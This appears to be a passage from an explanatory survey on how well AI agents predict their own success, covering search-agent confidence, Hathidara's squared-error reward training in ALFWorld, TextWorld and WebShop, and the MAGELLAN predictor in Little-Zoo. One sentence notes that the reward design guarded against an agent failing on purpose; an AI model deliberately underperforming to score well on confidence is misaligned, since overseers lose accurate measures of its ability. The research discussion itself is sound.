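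Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of their three sets of questions, the agent abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs and switched an average of 8.5 times per run. Low confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the result if the agent is about to drop it. After the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps. They advise letting the agent finish and then starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening during the run.

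The final confidence was much more informative here than in the coding tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, where the ordinary reviews had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. This may be because a searcher who finds a page that matches every clue has much better evidence of being right than a reviewer who reads a change to a program without running it.

### Training an agent on the outcome of its runs

Squared error can also serve as a training reward for an agent's confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (an imitation online store). At every step, the agent writes an action and a probability *q* that the whole episode will succeed. The reward for *q* is 1 − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is the outcome of the episode, so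 every step of an episode has the same label.

The agent first trained on recorded episodes. The table gives the AUROC of the agent's confidence over all steps of new episodes, and the AUROC of a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's reply.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
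| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Training improved the confidence considerably, but in two of the three environments the simple formula did better. The formula works because successful episodes end when the agent reaches its goal, while failed ones often continue until the limit. Suppose one episode in five succeeds, always after 10 steps, and the others fail after 50. Every step after the tenth then belongs to a failure. A predictor that gives lower confidence to later steps has an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about the task or the agent's actions. But at the first step, when a user most needs a forecast, it is useless because it gives every episode the same number.

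The same example shows how the Brier score can mislead. One episode in five succeeds, but the successful episodes are short and supply fewer than 5% of the steps, so an agent that always states 5% gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.05. When Hathidara trained the agent in live ALFWorld episodes, its Brier score over all steps fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version of the reward. A constant forecast would have done about as well, because about 5% of the steps came from successful episodes. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from learning this base rate.

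The first three steps give a fairer test, since step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50 there. With training, the agent's AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Its Brier score fell from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.16, which is slightly better on the whole than the 0.16 it would get by always stating the 20% success rate. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful episodes, up from 49% before training. The reward also counted success, which protects against deliberate failure, and the agent's success rate stayed near 20%.

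Almost all of this gain came from recognizing which tasks were hard. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC did not reliably improve; it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward. In live TextWorld episodes, the agent got better in the first few steps at telling its good attempts from its bad ones, but a control experiment did not establish that the confidence reward caused the improvement. The live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its episodes.

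One fault in the trained numbers comes from the reward. To keep the agent from stating only 0% or 100%, Hathidara added a bonus of 0.1 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) in one version, which is largest at 50%. The sum of a proper score and such a bonus is no longer proper. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

*q* = (*p* + 0.2) / 1.4.

Because of the bonus for middling numbers, the best number to state when the success probability is 5% is 18%. The agent trained with this reward stated 16% on average, when about 5% of its steps belonged to successful episodes, so the reward roughly accounts for its apparent overconfidence. Another version rewarded the agent for stating numbers that differed from its average on the same task. It had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the version with the bonus for middling numbers.

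### Predictors that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that the agent's abilities stay the same, but an agent's success probabilities change while it is still learning. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts a 20% chance of success for a certain kind of goal, and practice then raises the agent's success rate to 80%. The old forecast now has an expected squared error of 0.52, while an up-to-date forecast of 80% would have 0.16.

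*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) keeps the predictor up to date by training it alongside the agent. The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters that learns by trial and error in a text world called Little-Zoo. Its goals range from picking up an object to growing plants, herbivores and carnivores, which requires combining objects in the right order. About 80% of the goals are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because the lion needs prey, the prey needs plants, and the plants need water.

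After each episode, a program stores the goal and whether the agent achieved it. A second copy of the language model, with a small network on top, estimates the probability that the agent will achieve a given goal. The researchers repeatedly train this copy on the most recent episodes, using cross-entropy instead of squared error, and keep older versions of it. If the new and old versions give different probabilities for a goal, the agent's ability is probably changing, so the agent practices that goal more often than goals it has already mastered or can't achieve.

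Because the predictor takes the goal as text, a result on one goal also changes its forecasts for similar goals. The table compares the predictor with two simpler methods on goals the agent had never practiced. One method keeps a success record for each goal, and the other keeps one for each category, which requires an expert to sort the goals first. The figures are the differences between predicted and actual success rates, averaged over training.

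| Goal | *MAGELLAN* | Record for each goal | Record for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Keeping a separate record for each goal doesn't help with a new goal, because the record starts at zero whatever the agent has learned elsewhere. This method scored perfectly on carnivores only because the agent trained with it never learned to grow them. *MAGELLAN* did almost as well as the method that relied on an expert. It was least accurate on the hardest goals, where the agent's skill did not fully carry over from practiced goals to new ones. Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network on top, which shows that the predictor needed to learn which goals belong together.

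They also replaced all the goals with new ones at several points during training. When the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, *MAGELLAN* identified the new carnivore goals, and the agent kept improving about as fast as with the expert's categories. When the agent had stopped improving on everything, it found something new to learn sooner with the expert's categories than with *MAGELLAN*.

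Continual feedback also gives a predictor labels for goals that were unfamiliar when training began. The models that Yax and colleagues trained had no such labels for new subjects, and their confidence on those subjects reflected how consistent their answers were more than how accurate they were. The models in the contract experiment received at most eight results as feedback in the prompt. This made some of them more cautious but did little to help them tell which tasks they could solve.

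If a predictor learns only from recent results, using fewer attempts makes its estimate more current but increases the effect of chance. With the last 100 attempts at one kind of goal and a success rate near 50%, chance gives an error of about 5 percentage points. If the rate rose steadily from 40% to 60% over those attempts, their average is also 10 points below the current rate. Sharing information between goals eases this problem, as long as the goals are similar.

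Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they tested only small models in a controlled environment. Little-Zoo also provides an immediate and reliable label after each of 500,000 episodes, which real tasks usually don't. The work on open conjectures took almost three weeks and produced 87 usable labels, only nine of them successes. An agent learning its limits from results like these would learn slowly, and a new model might well replace it before it had enough.
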